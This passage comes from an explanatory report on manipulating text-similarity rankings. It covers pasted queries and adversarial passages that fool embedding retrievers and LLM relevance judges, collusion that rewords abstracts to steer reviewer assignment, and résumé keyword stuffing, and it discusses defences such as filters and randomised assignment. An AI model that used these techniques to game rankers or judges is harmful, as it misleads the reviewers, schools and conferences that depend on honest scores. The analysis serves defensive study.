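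Scrambled words rank higher than a sensible passage about something else, and Tamber and Lin suggest this is because scrambled text has no coherent context to compete with the query. This is consistent with mean pooling. A passage about gardening pulls the mean towards gardening, while random words point in many directions and partly cancel out, so the query determines the vector's direction.

None of these texts teaches or answers anything, so this is a complete failure for a criterion that requires coverage. But mentioning the outcome once in an unrelated lesson would barely have raised the score, and most authors who wanted a higher score would start from a better text.

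### Passages that are already on the topic

In a smaller test, closer to what a textbook editor might do, Tamber and Lin added the query once to the beginning of passages that were relevant but not the best available. With BGE-large, they used the passage ranked fifth for each query, and it rose to first place 54.6% of the time. Random passages with the same addition never reached first place.

The altered passages were readable and on topic, but they contained no more of the answer than the originals. In a teaching resource, this would be strategic text. A shortlist of the best resources could therefore change substantially if one author added a single sentence. Tamber and Lin changed only one passage at a time, so they did not measure what would happen if every author added one.

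The form of the query also matters, because outcomes are statements, while most search queries are questions or fragments. Tamber and Lin repeated the test with one copy of the query on five specialist collections. In two of them, SciFact and Climate-FEVER, the queries are factual claims. BGE-large ranked passages of scrambled words containing the claim first 85.6% of the time in SciFact and 91.7% in Climate-FEVER, compared with 3.5% for search queries. Ordinary random passages containing the claim ranked first 18.1% of the time in both collections. In the other three collections, passages of scrambled words containing the query ranked first between 34% and 48% of the time.

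SciFact has only about 5,000 passages, so fewer passages compete for first place. Climate-FEVER has 5.4 million, so the size of the collection can't explain its result. Tamber and Lin think the reason may be that the queries are claims. A passage that supports a claim often restates it, whereas a passage that answers a question rarely repeats the question, so a model may have learned to treat a restated claim as a very good match. An outcome such as "students can explain how vaccines work" is closer to a claim than to a question. If Tamber and Lin are right, the percentages for ordinary search queries understate the risk for outcome statements.

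### A language model as judge

Search companies and researchers also use large language models instead of people to judge relevance. Tamber and Lin had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o rate their altered passages from 0 to 3. A passage should get a 3 if it is "dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer", and a 2 if it has some answer that is unclear or hidden among extraneous information.

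Pasting the query into unrelated text almost never misled GPT-4o, which gave a 3 to at most 0.2% of these passages, however many copies were added. It did much worse when Tamber and Lin added one random off-topic sentence to the start of relevant passages, giving 53.2% of them a 3. Adding two random sentences raised the share slightly, to 55.7%, while placing the single sentence in the middle or at the end lowered it to about 31%.

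By the scale's wording, most of these passages should have received a 2, because they contain the answer along with extraneous information. GPT-4o gave 97.9% of them a 2 or higher, which is not a mistake. The added sentence was a large part of the text, since passages in the collection average three and a half sentences. GPT-4o gave a 3 to 41.4% of the passages even when the added sentence was potentially hateful.

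The embedding models had nearly the opposite weakness. They gave high scores to text that covered nothing, but adding an unrelated sentence to a passage usually kept it from ranking first. With one such sentence at the start, the altered passage outranked every other passage, including its own original, in 2.5% to 9.9% of cases. It stayed in the top five in 33% to 66% of cases, so the drop in rank was often small.

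| Requirement for a resource | Embedding models | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the outcome | Often ranked nonsense first after three copies of the query | Almost never gave nonsense a perfect score |
| Excludes unrelated matter | Usually ranked the altered passage below the original | Gave a perfect score to about half of the altered passages |

Tamber and Lin found that many of the passages that misled GPT-4o with unrelated sentences also misled a retriever or a reranker, a second model that reorders search results. A school that uses both a language model and a retrieval model may therefore not be able to rely on each to catch what the other misses.

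GPT-4o's resistance to repeated queries was also limited. When Tamber and Lin added the query to relevant passages that GPT-4o had scored 2, the model raised the score to 3 in 46.0% of cases and lowered it in about 6%. Some of the increases may be reasonable, since stating the question first may make an existing answer easier to recognise, but the passages contained no more of the answer than before. A model that reliably rejects nonsense can still give an incomplete lesson a higher score because the lesson states its outcome.

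The judge was especially likely to accept text written by language models. Tamber and Lin asked GPT-4o to write a perfectly relevant passage for each query, then added an unrelated sentence at the start. As a judge, GPT-4o gave a score of 3 to 93.0% of the 50-word passages and to all of the 200-word ones, which had more relevant text to outweigh the addition. A platform that used the same language model to write and review its resources would have reason to check how often the model overlooks unrelated text.

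When Tamber and Lin told GPT-4o not to give a perfect score of 3 to passages with random or unrelated content, the share of such passages that received one fell from about 42% to about 10%, averaged over different positions and numbers of sentences. But its ratings of ordinary passages then agreed less well with human ratings, with the average error rising from 0.56 to 0.64 points on one set of queries and from 0.46 to 0.56 on another. Tamber and Lin also trained two classifiers to detect altered passages. The better one missed at most 2.2% of passages with an inserted query in any collection, while the other missed up to 11.6%. The two classifiers differed only in the unrelated sentences they had seen in training.

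### Newer judges

Wording can also sway judges newer than GPT-4o. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They added one sentence to passages that both people and the models had judged not relevant. The added sentence was either the query alone, such as "do goldfish grow", a sentence that used the query's words without saying anything about the question, or one that answered the question without using those words.

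Yu and colleagues conclude that the wording and length of a passage can strongly affect these judges' ratings. In Tamber and Lin's tests, though, even the small, older Llama-3.1 8B resisted pasted search queries almost as well as GPT-4o did. It was less resistant when the query was a claim, rating about 40% of the scrambled SciFact passages highly relevant or better, compared with about 1% for search queries.

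The four judges in the 2026 study also tended to overrate unaltered passages. When they had to choose between relevant and not relevant, they overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated 2% to 11%. Their confidence was about the same whether they were right or wrong, so sending only the uncertain cases to a person would catch few of the mistakes. Comparing two passages gave better results. When a model picked the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time, but its pick changed with the order in 24% to 45% of comparisons.

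*The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with somewhat larger models, adding an English query phrase raised the share of overrated passages from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. But results vary so much between models that a school can't assume a newer judge is safer.

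### Text optimised against the embedding

To find out how high a meaningless text can score, researchers also use programs that search for the text with the highest similarity. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, used such a search to produce passages that would rank highly for many queries, including queries the program had not seen. With the original Contriever, one passage appeared in the top 20 for 75% to 84% of new queries, depending on the dataset. With DPR and ANCE, two retrievers trained on labelled questions, one passage reached the top 20 for at most 1% of new queries. Fifty passages raised that to 12% to 34%.

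These passages had no effect on BM25, an older ranking method that counts shared words. When Zhong and colleagues optimised text for BM25 directly, they got one word repeated 50 times, which never ranked highly. Word counting could still fail in alignment review, because their passages had to match many different queries, and an author writing to one published outcome has an easier task.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, developed a stronger search program, GASLITE, and tested it on nine popular retrievers. Each test passage began with a fixed statement unrelated to the query. The statement alone never ranked in the top ten, but when optimised text was added after it, the passage ranked first for every one of about 50 queries on all nine models.

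Ben-Tov and Sharif also used the program for a harder task, producing one passage that would rank highly for varied queries about a concept, such as mortgages or Harry Potter. They gave the program half of the queries about each concept and tested the passage on the other half. The table compares this method with appending a known query.

| Model | Similarity measure | Known query appended, ranked first | Known query appended, in the top ten | Optimised for a concept, in the top ten |
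|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | Cosine | 27% | 59% | 43% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 10% | 33% | 12% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 29% | 57% | 17% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 84% | 90% | 51% |
| Contriever | Dot product | 59% | 96% | 100% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 14% | 59% | 99% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 6% | 31% | 29% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 12% | 45% | 25% |

Ben-Tov and Sharif consider the last column the more realistic case because someone who wants to mislead a search engine can't know exactly what people will type. In alignment review, a resource's author usually does know the reference text if it is a published outcome. The relevant results are therefore those in the columns for a known query, which required no optimisation.

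Appending one copy of the query worked much better here than in most of Tamber and Lin's tests, probably because the fixed statement was short and the query made up a large part of the passage. Adding more copies worked less well than adding one.

Ben-Tov and Sharif later added three newer retrievers to their tests. With Qwen3-Embedding, a 2025 model built on a large language model, the passage ranked first 98% of the time when they only appended the query. Optimised text did no better, at 96%. Appending the query put the passage first 38% of the time with Stella, another retriever built on a language model, and 16% with GTE-ModernBERT. *Robustness Risk of Conversational Retrieval* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Embedding also ranked conversational noise near the top of search results, and that adding a prompt to the query largely fixed this. Stella and several GTE models were much less affected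 by the noise.

### Why a text near the average ranks highly

Suppose a course has n outcomes with vectors q₁ to qₙ, each of length 1, and a text has the vector p, also of length 1. The text's average cosine with the outcomes is

(q₁ · p + … + qₙ · p) / n = m · p

where m is the mean of the outcome vectors. This is largest when p points in the same direction as m, and its value is then the length of m. If the outcomes have an average cosine of c with each other, that length is

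|m| = √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

For three outcomes with c = 0.7, this gives an average cosine of √0.8, or about 0.89. A text that repeated one of the outcomes would have cosines of about 1, 0.7 and 0.7, which average 0.80. A text whose vector points in the mean direction therefore matches the three outcomes better on average than a copy of any one of them, and GASLITE searches for such a text. For three unrelated outcomes (c = 0), the best possible average falls to 0.58, which helps explain why Ben-Tov and Sharif found very diverse sets of queries much harder to match with one passage.

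A good lesson on all three outcomes might have a vector in roughly the same direction, but so might a meaningless text. An embedding model assigns a vector to any string of tokens, sensible or not. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁴⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and only a tiny fraction of them are readable. Developers train the models almost entirely on natural text, so training does little to keep the vectors of unreadable strings away from those of good answers. With so many strings, some are likely to have vectors very close to that of almost any natural text.

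In one example, for a query about the name of Hopalong Cassidy's horse, the E5 model gave a cosine similarity of 0.91 to a passage stating that the horse was named Topper. It gave 0.98 to a passage that began with an insult to disabled people and continued with a jumble of words that included "horse", "hunter" and "cassidy" but not "Topper".

### Dot product and the shape of the space

Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product also depends on the lengths of the vectors, so a text with a longer vector can have a higher dot product with every query. The highest possible cosine similarity is 1, which an exact copy of the query reaches if the model embeds queries and passages in the same way. The dot product has no maximum, so a passage can score higher than an exact copy of the query. In one test with Contriever-MS, the query about the horse scored 2.36 with itself and 4.29 with an optimised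 passage.

Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that models using the dot product are more vulnerable, but their results support this only for some models. In the last column of the table, the average is 63% for the four dot-product models and 26% for the five cosine models. Without the two versions of Contriever, the dot-product average falls to 27%. Contriever's optimised passages had unusually long vectors, while those for mMPNet did not, and the researchers don't know why. A filter that discarded passages with such long vectors worked well on Contriever-MS. Even after Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted their program to avoid the filter, ten optimised passages reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries, down from nearly all. Cosine similarity isn't affected by vector length, so a school that compares resources with outcomes has little reason to use anything else.

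Among the models that use cosine similarity, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that vulnerability was related to how evenly a model spreads texts over the embedding space. If a model spread texts evenly over 768 dimensions, two random texts would have a cosine close to 0. Many models crowd all texts into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. In the single-query test, the unrelated statements had an average cosine with the queries of 0.69 under E5 and 0.02 under MiniLM. One optimised passage reached the top ten for 43% of a concept's queries with E5 and for 12% with MiniLM.

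One possible reason follows from the formula for |m|. In a narrow cone, the queries have high cosines with each other, so one point can be close to all of them. But the other passages are in the cone too, and an optimised text has to outscore them to rank highly. Arctic, the most vulnerable of the five models, may be an exception to the pattern. Its average cosine between queries and unrelated statements was 0.17, though this is only a rough guide to how similar random texts are to each other.

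Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the relationship as a correlation and leave its cause open. Li and colleagues found a similar relationship in newer retrievers: a high average cosine between texts was the clearest sign that rewording a query would disrupt the results. When they trained a model to spread its text embeddings more evenly, its robustness did not consistently improve. A school choosing a model could use the average cosine between unrelated texts as an easily computed warning sign, but it would still have to test the model on reworded resources.

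### What optimised text requires

GASLITE needs the embedding model's weights, which are public for many popular retrievers but not for commercial ones such as Voyage, the best model in the video study. Text optimised for one model also rarely works on another. Zhong and colleagues found no transfer between model families, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found transfer mainly between closely related models, such as the two versions of Contriever. Li and colleagues report that transferring optimised passages was largely ineffective with newer retrievers. Newer retrievers were also less vulnerable than older ones to text optimised with full access to their weights.

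The text is also usually gibberish. A filter for unnatural language removed the original GASLITE passages, although versions that Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted to read more naturally kept most of their success. Some of these are grammatical sentences that make little sense together, so a person who read the whole resource would still reject it. An author can copy an outcome statement into a readable lesson on the right topic without access to the model, and such a filter would not flag the lesson.

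## Conference abstracts and résumés worded to match a known target

Most of the retrieval experiments used text that no publisher would sell, such as a query pasted into an unrelated passage. A publisher is more likely to take a real lesson and change a few sentences. Researchers have tested edits of roughly that size on research paper abstracts and résumés. In both cases the author can find out which text theirs will be compared with, just as a publisher can read a course's outcomes.

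### How conferences match papers with reviewers

The largest artificial intelligence conferences receive tens of thousands of papers, too many for the organisers to match to suitable reviewers by hand. Instead, a program estimates how well each reviewer knows each paper's subject. It usually combines this estimate with bids, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review.

Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, examined how conferences estimate reviewers' expertise. Many use SPECTER, an embedding model for scientific papers. Its developers trained it to place two papers close together if one cites the other. For reviewer assignment, SPECTER uses only a paper's title and abstract, which it turns into a vector of 768 numbers.

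The program takes the cosine between the submitted paper p and each of the reviewer's past papers q₁ to qₙ, by default the ten most recent. It then pools the cosines into one score, usually by one of two rules:

mean score = (cos(p, q₁) + … + cos(p, qₙ)) / n

maximum score = the largest of cos(p, q₁), …, cos(p, qₙ)

Suppose one of a reviewer's ten papers has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the submission and the other nine have 0.60. The mean score is 0.62 and the maximum is 0.80. If the author rewords the abstract so that the highest similarity rises to 0.90 and the others stay the same, the maximum score rises by 0.10 but the mean rises by only 0.01.

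Conferences generally prefer the maximum because it has matched reviewers more accurately. Someone who has written on five subjects can review a paper on any of them, and the mean would penalise that breadth. But the maximum can go wrong even when nobody is trying to influence it. *RATE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who specialises in language models that look up documents but once co-authored a paper on graph learning without being an expert in it. That one paper could rank the reviewer highly for a submission about graphs.

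### From 101st place to the top five

Some researchers form collusion rings, groups that arrange to review each other's papers favourably. Organisers have mostly looked for these rings in the bids reviewers place on papers they want to review, and some conferences have stopped using bids, assuming that text similarity is hard to manipulate. Hsieh and colleagues tested this assumption on 3,218 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine learning conference, and 7,900 of its reviewers.

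The researchers simulated pairs of authors and reviewers working together. In the main tests, the reviewer started out ranked 101st in similarity to the author's paper. OpenReview, a platform that many of these conferences use, sets the score to zero for anyone ranked below 100th, so such a reviewer would be very unlikely to be assigned the paper. Since most papers have three to six reviewers, the researchers measured how often the reviewer reached the top five.

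The reviewer could choose which past papers to list, as many conferences allow. The author could add a little background and some vocabulary from the reviewer's work to the abstract, as long as it still read naturally and remained true to the paper. A person checked and edited the changes in 25 pairs, while a language model made them without supervision in the larger tests. The last figure in the table comes from the researchers' conference summary, *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*.

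| Past papers listed | Abstract | Pooling | Reached the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the closest one | Reworded, with a person checking | None needed | 92% |
| Only the closest one | Reworded automatically | None needed | 93% |
| Only the closest one | Unchanged | None needed | 41% |
| The usual list | Reworded automatically | Maximum | 49% |
| The usual list | Reworded automatically | Mean | 32% |
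| At least ten papers required | Reworded automatically | Mean | 19% |

The 93% comes from 300 pairs, and each of the last three figures comes from 100. The 92% is less precise because it comes from only 25 pairs, but it suggests that keeping the abstract sensible did little to hinder the colluders.

In one paper-reviewer pair, the paper was about combining language models with image models. The author's side added a sentence of background about robots finding objects in unfamiliar places, a theme of the reviewer's listed paper, and the reviewer rose from 101st to first in the ranking. Shared words could raise the score even when the abstract used them in a different sense. For example, "manifold" is a technical term in geometry, but the language model could work it into an abstract in its everyday sense of "many times over".

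A reviewer in 101st place out of 7,900 is in the top 1.3% and may well be competent to review the paper, so the harm in those cases comes more from the collusion than from a lack of expertise. Lack of expertise matters more further down the ranking, where the method still worked fairly often. With one listed paper and automatic rewording, 83% of reviewers who started in 501st place reached the top five, as did 67% of those who started in 1001st place. Similarity falls only gradually through the middle of the ranking, so a modest increase moves a reviewer past hundreds of others.

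A higher starting similarity still helped a pair reach the top five. Hsieh and colleagues compared pairs that started at the same rank but had different cosines, which happens because some subjects have more close reviewers than others. Among pairs that started at rank 101, 99% of those in the top quarter by similarity reached the top five, compared with 82% of those in the bottom quarter.

The colluders didn't need to know who else would be reviewing. Conferences often publish their reviewer lists afterwards, so a pair could test an abstract against the previous year's list. The ranks reviewers reached on the 2022 list correlated with those on the 2023 list at 0.62 to 0.93, depending on the starting rank.

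These experiments measured similarity ranks and left out bids, reviewer workload limits and conflicts of interest, any of which could change which reviewer is assigned a paper. They also don't show how often real authors do this. Hsieh and colleagues think it may already be happening, but they stress that high similarity in past data does not show that anyone colluded.

### Mean or maximum

The 41% in the table required no change to the abstract. It must come from a comparison in which the other reviewers' scores were the mean similarity of their papers, because a reviewer scored by the maximum gains nothing by dropping less similar papers. Under the mean, the reviewer in the earlier example could raise their score from 0.62 to 0.80 by listing only the closest paper, while the other reviewers' scores still included their less relevant work.

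Hsieh and colleagues recommend the mean as the safer rule. With full lists of papers, rewording the abstract reached 32% under the mean and 49% under the maximum. But the mean may be the worse choice if reviewers can shorten their lists freely. Dropping papers and rewording the abstract together reached 93% under the mean, whereas only the rewording helps under the maximum. The comparison isn't exact, because a more focused rewording might do better than 49% under the maximum. Still, the mean seems to protect a conference only if the conference also controls which papers are averaged.

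Requiring ten papers brought the rate down to 19%. All the reviewers in that test had at least ten publications, but some in the 32% test may have had fewer, which could explain part of the difference.

However, long lists can make matching worse for honest reviewers. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system that selects some of a reviewer's past papers to suit each submission. It ordered 75.9% of pairs correctly when it used three papers, 72.9% with one and 73.0% with five. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that less relevant papers obscure what a reviewer knows best. ICML, another large machine learning conference, asks its reviewers to "include only relevant papers". An honest reviewer who follows this advice could end up with the same list as a colluder targeting one submission.

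As a compromise, Hsieh and colleagues suggest using the 75th percentile of the cosines. With ten papers, that percentile lies between the third and fourth highest values, so raising the highest cosine doesn't change it. A colluding author would have to match several of the reviewer's papers at once.

A school that compares a resource with several reference texts would face a similar choice. If the references are different accepted lessons on the same topic, using the maximum similarity makes some sense, because a good lesson may resemble only one of them. It makes much less sense for a list of outcomes, because a resource has to cover them all. For example, the maximum would rank a resource with cosines of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20 with three outcomes above one with 0.60 for each.

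| Pooling | First resource | Second resource |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Lowest | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If the 0.20 means that the first resource leaves out an outcome, only ranking by the lowest cosine puts the two resources in the order a reviewer would. This ranking would not stop an author from restating every outcome. It also would not help if publishers could choose the outcomes they are scored on, because they could leave out the ones their lessons cover badly, just as a reviewer can leave out past papers.

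### Whether readers noticed

Hsieh and colleagues also tested whether reviewers would notice the altered abstracts. They recruited 58 people who held or were studying for a PhD and had recently reviewed for conferences in the field. Each person skimmed two papers for about ten minutes and answered questions about them, without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers randomly gave each paper either an altered abstract or a control abstract, which a language model had paraphrased without targeting any reviewer.

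| Response | Altered abstracts | Control abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Not consistent with the paper | 24.2% | 6.3% |
| Not coherent | 25.8% | 14.6% |
| Complaint about writing style | 25.4% | 8.2% |
| Complaint about content missing from the paper | 13.6% | 4.1% |

Readers were significantly more likely to call the altered abstracts inconsistent with the paper. The difference in coherence was not significant, but the study had only 67 reviews of altered abstracts and 49 of controls, so it could easily have missed a real difference. No participant suspected that anyone had tampered with an abstract.

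The complaints about the controls show that ordinary abstracts have the same faults. Because the paraphrasing might have introduced those faults, the researchers checked the original abstracts. For every type of complaint, they found at least one original to which they thought it also applied. An author whose abstract mentions something the paper never discusses can therefore blame careless writing, and that explanation will usually be true.

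A reviewer's complaint that an abstract is inconsistent would be weak evidence of tampering. If 100 of 10,000 submitted abstracts were altered and one person read each, reviewers would call roughly 24 of the altered abstracts inconsistent. At the control group's rate of 6.3%, they would also call about 620 of the unaltered abstracts inconsistent, so fewer than 4% of the complaints would concern an altered abstract. The 6.3% represents only about three reviews, so the true rate could be quite different, but complaints about unaltered abstracts would still outnumber those about altered ones unless tampering were common.

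The test may even overstate how often readers notice, because nobody checked the altered abstracts before the participants saw them, the abstracts contained more added vocabulary than those in the main experiments, and the questions drew attention to the abstract. Earlier researchers had fooled assignment programs by hiding text in a paper's PDF file, which is much harder to explain away if someone finds it.

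Alignment reviewers should have an easier task than these participants. A background sentence in an abstract may be true, so readers have little reason to object to it. Stating an outcome in a lesson is a claim about what the lesson teaches, and an expert with the list of outcomes can check that claim by looking for the explanation and exercises. Someone who only skims the opening page for ten minutes might not do much better than the conference reviewers did.

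### What conferences have changed

Hsieh and colleagues reported the problem to the affected conference platform. They write that the platform has since introduced safeguards based on their recommendations and that a major conference has used them, but they don't say what the safeguards are. They had also looked briefly at SPECTER's successor, SPECTER2, and found similar weaknesses. OpenReview's guide, *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually*, now recommends combining SPECTER2 with another model and explains how conferences can exclude publications that reviewers deselect.

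More public information is available about random assignment, which Hsieh and colleagues also recommend. A program gives each possible match a probability, up to a set limit, and draws the assignments at random instead of always choosing the reviewers with the highest scores. If the limit is one half, even a reviewer who is certain to rank first gets the paper at most half the time. This works whether the colluders manipulated a bid, an abstract or a list of papers. Xu, Fang and colleagues report that NeurIPS first used random assignment in 2024, with moderate randomness to keep the matches close to the best available.

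AAAI, another large artificial intelligence conference, used a similar method in 2026 to match 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers. In the first phase, the assignments kept 97.2% of the highest quality the program could have achieved, according to *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026). "Quality" here means the sum of the similarity scores after adjustment for bids, so the figure doesn't directly measure whether the reviews were worse. Any inflation of the scores by colluders would also count as quality.

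AAAI's program also favoured reviewers from a mix of regions and tried to avoid assigning past co-authors to review the same paper. Bids had a large effect on the scores, since an eager bid changed a text similarity s to s^0.25, which turns 0.50 into 0.84. The program therefore penalised pairs of reviewers who bid on each other's papers. The previous year's method would have assigned 950 such pairs in the first phase, and the new one assigned none. In the second phase, subject areas made up 30% of the score before bids, because the organisers had found that the text model didn't fully capture them. Authors and reviewers report their own subject areas, so they could misstate those too.

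Conferences also threaten severe penalties. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook lists rejection of all the colluders' papers and a report to their institutions. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, warn that collusion may lead ICML to reject every paper by any author of the offending paper. Such penalties may deter people whose bids or messages could give them away, but they probably deter rewording less, since the human test suggests that an abstract alone would rarely prove anything.

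### Résumés ranked against job advertisements

Job applicants have an even more obvious text to match, the job advertisement. For *Attacks against Ranking Algorithms with Text Embeddings* (2021), Samadi, Banerjee and Nilizadeh collected 100 real résumés from people in computer science and 50 job advertisements from the website Indeed. They ranked the résumés for each job by cosine similarity to the advertisement, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model from 2018. They then added words or phrases from the advertisement to one résumé at a time, leaving the other 99 unchanged, and ranked them again.

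The altered résumé rose by 16 places on average. More than 65 of the 100 résumés had an average rise of more than ten places. With TF-IDF, an older method that counts shared words and gives rarer ones more weight, the average rise was 25 places. Samadi and colleagues don't say how much added text the 16-place and 25-place averages are based on.

A rise of 16 places is larger than it may seem. A résumé in first place can't rise at all and one in 100th place can rise by 99, so the average over all the résumés can't exceed

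(0 + 1 + … + 99) / 100 = 49.5

The 16-place rise is therefore about a third of the possible gain. Under TF-IDF, adding ten single words raised résumés by an average of 48 places, so almost every résumé reached the top or came very close. The embedding model was harder to influence than TF-IDF, but still quite susceptible.

The effect of two-word phrases on the embedding ranking levelled off as their number grew.

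| Two-word phrases added | Average rise in places |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 21 |
| 20 | about 30 |
| 50 | about 28 |

The drop from 30 to 28 is weak evidence that stuffing a résumé with too many phrases starts to count against the applicant. The program seems to have drawn the phrases from a list of 50, sorted by how much each would help that résumé. Adding 20 used the most helpful ones, and adding 50 used the whole list, including the least helpful. The result shows that the later phrases added nothing useful, but it doesn't show that the score detects stuffing.

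The study also doesn't separate honest applicants from dishonest ones. Samadi and colleagues write that applicants can't claim skills they lack and would choose only phrases that suit their experience, but the experiment added the highest-scoring phrases automatically, and they report no check that these were true of the applicant. An honest applicant might gain almost as much as the average if the phrases fit their background, but very little if they don't.

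### Résumés in the age of language models

The 2021 experiment is now mostly of historical interest because both applicants and employers have changed their tools. Applicants can ask a language model to rewrite a whole résumé for each job, which produces fluent sentences instead of a list of added phrases. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) cites reports that 45% of companies in the United States and 43% in Japan have introduced AI tools into hiring, although these figures cover more than résumé ranking. It proposes giving a language model example résumés, partly because keyword matching can overlook suitable candidates.

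Language models that read résumés are also sensitive to wording. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created fictional candidates with set levels of competence and several résumés for each, varying features such as wording, structure and polish. Before any scoring, they removed versions that changed the evidence of what the candidate could do. Across six set-ups with open language models, a model could identify stronger candidates and still make different decisions about the same candidate. Prompting models in the chat format they were trained on helped several of them pick better candidates, but their decisions still varied with presentation.

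This study makes an important improvement on the 2021 one by keeping the evidence of competence fixed. However, it deals with presentation in general rather than how much an applicant gains by tailoring a résumé to a particular advertisement. To measure that gain, researchers could tell a language model to tailor résumés without adding facts, and have people check that it added none. They could then rank the originals and the tailored versions with both a current embedding model and a language model. Samadi and colleagues' 16 places are a poor guide to the result because the ranking model and tailoring method are out of date.

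### When matching the wording is honest

Careers advisers routinely tell applicants to adapt their résumés to the job, and this is usually honest. Someone who has spent years "keeping the books" might write "financial reporting" if the advertisement does. The work is the same, and the new wording helps both programs and human readers recognise it. Retrievers tend to favour passages that use the same form of a name as the query, so a qualified applicant who uses different terms may score too low.

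Rewording can make a ranking more or less accurate. Suppose A and B are qualified for a job and C and D are not. B describes the relevant experience in unusual terms, so rewording B's résumé to match the job posting could make the ranking more accurate. C has worked in the same industry but in a different role, so rewording C's résumé the same way could make the ranking less accurate.

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order |
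|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original résumés | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3 of 4 |
| B adopts the advertisement's terms | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4 of 4 |
| C then copies them too | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 2 of 4 |

B and C may have made identical edits, but they differ in whether they have done the work they describe, which the similarity score doesn't measure. Banning the advertisement's wording would stop C, but it would also return B to a rank below C.

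An accurate edit can still be dishonest if its emphasis is misleading. The sentence about robots in the altered abstract may have been accurate, and a paper on language and images could reasonably mention them, but it gave a passing connection enough weight to change who was likely to review the paper. Similarly, a reviewer who lists a single real publication has written nothing false, but the list misrepresents what that person mostly works on.

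Replacing "average" with "arithmetic mean" in a teaching resource to match the outcome is honest if the lesson teaches the arithmetic mean. It may also help learners, who will probably meet the term in an exam. Stating at the start of a chapter that students will learn to design an experiment is honest only if they get to design one. Harder cases fall in between, such as a chapter that mentions experimental design on every page but has only one short exercise on designing an experiment. An expert can judge whether one exercise is enough, but a similarity score may rise with each mention.

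## Writers competing for rank over repeated rounds

In the experiments on abstracts and résumés, a text usually changed while its competitors stayed the same. Publishers competing for a school's shortlist would see which resources ranked highest, revise their own and try again. Since 2017, researchers at the Technion, a university in Israel, have studied this process by having students, and later language models, repeatedly revise short documents to rank higher for a search query. Nobody tested whether readers learned anything from the documents, but annotators judged many of them for relevance and quality, so the competitions show how content can change when all the writers are trying to rank higher.

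### The first competitions

Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, ran the original competition with 52 students on an information retrieval course. It covered 31 queries, such as "used car parts", nearly all with five competitors each. Everyone began with the same example of a relevant document and wrote plain text of up to 150 words. After each of eight rounds, the students saw all the documents for their query in ranked order, but not the scores or the formula, and could then revise. At first, the top document earned two thirds of a point of extra exam credit and the others one third.

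The ranker combined 25 features of the text, such as how often the query's words appeared, and was not an embedding model. From the second round, it also scored documents higher for differing from the starting example. It sometimes moved a document down a place if annotators thought it was stuffed with keywords.

The organisers told the students that the ranker would penalise low-quality documents and, from the second round, advised them to move away from the starting example. They didn't reveal the ranker's formula or features, but the losers' documents gradually came to resemble the winners'. Imitation makes sense in a simple case where documents differ only in their share of query words, and the score rises to a single peak and then falls as that share increases. If a document with 5% query words loses to one with 10%, the peak must be above 5%. The loser can't gain by using fewer query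 words and may gain by moving towards the winner, who has no reason to change. Raifer and colleagues proved that if every author moves to the nearest text that could still be the peak, each minimises their worst possible regret, given what the others do. The students behaved much as if the real ranker had a single peak, although it didn't.

The researchers could also predict winners without the formula. When a new document took first place, a classifier picked it out from the previous round's losers about 75% of the time, compared with 24% for random guessing. The classifier looked at which words each writer had added or removed and how similar the document was to the last winner. The study reports this result as 88% accuracy, but labelling every document a loser would score 75% on that measure.

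Over the eight rounds, the share of documents that annotators judged relevant generally fell. This was partly because the ranker rewarded documents for moving away from the starting example, and students responded by adding noise and irrelevant information. Keyword stuffing became rarer until the fifth round, when the organisers raised the prize for first place to a full point and stopped rewarding fourth and fifth place. It then became more common. The timing suggests that higher stakes encouraged stuffing, though no comparison group kept the old rewards.

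### Copying a bad winner

When writers imitate the top-ranked document, they spread whatever it contains. In *Driving the Herd*, Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2021) tested this with 100 students by planting a document of their own at the top of some rankings, regardless of its score. For the query "barbados", which represented a request for information about the island's history, one planted document described two pirates. When the planted documents were off-topic, the relevance of the students' documents dropped sharply over five rounds. This drop did not occur in competitions without a planted document.

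In other competitions, the planted document was relevant but avoided the query's words, for example by calling Barbados "Bimshire". Students then removed those words from their documents, even though they knew that search engines rank documents higher for containing them, and this ranker did too. They began to put the words back in the last round or two, presumably because their ranks had fallen.

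A similarity score could cause the same problem without anyone planting a document. If a resource that mostly restates its outcomes tops a published list, other publishers may imitate it, including some who would otherwise have written a proper lesson.

### Language models against students under an embedding ranker

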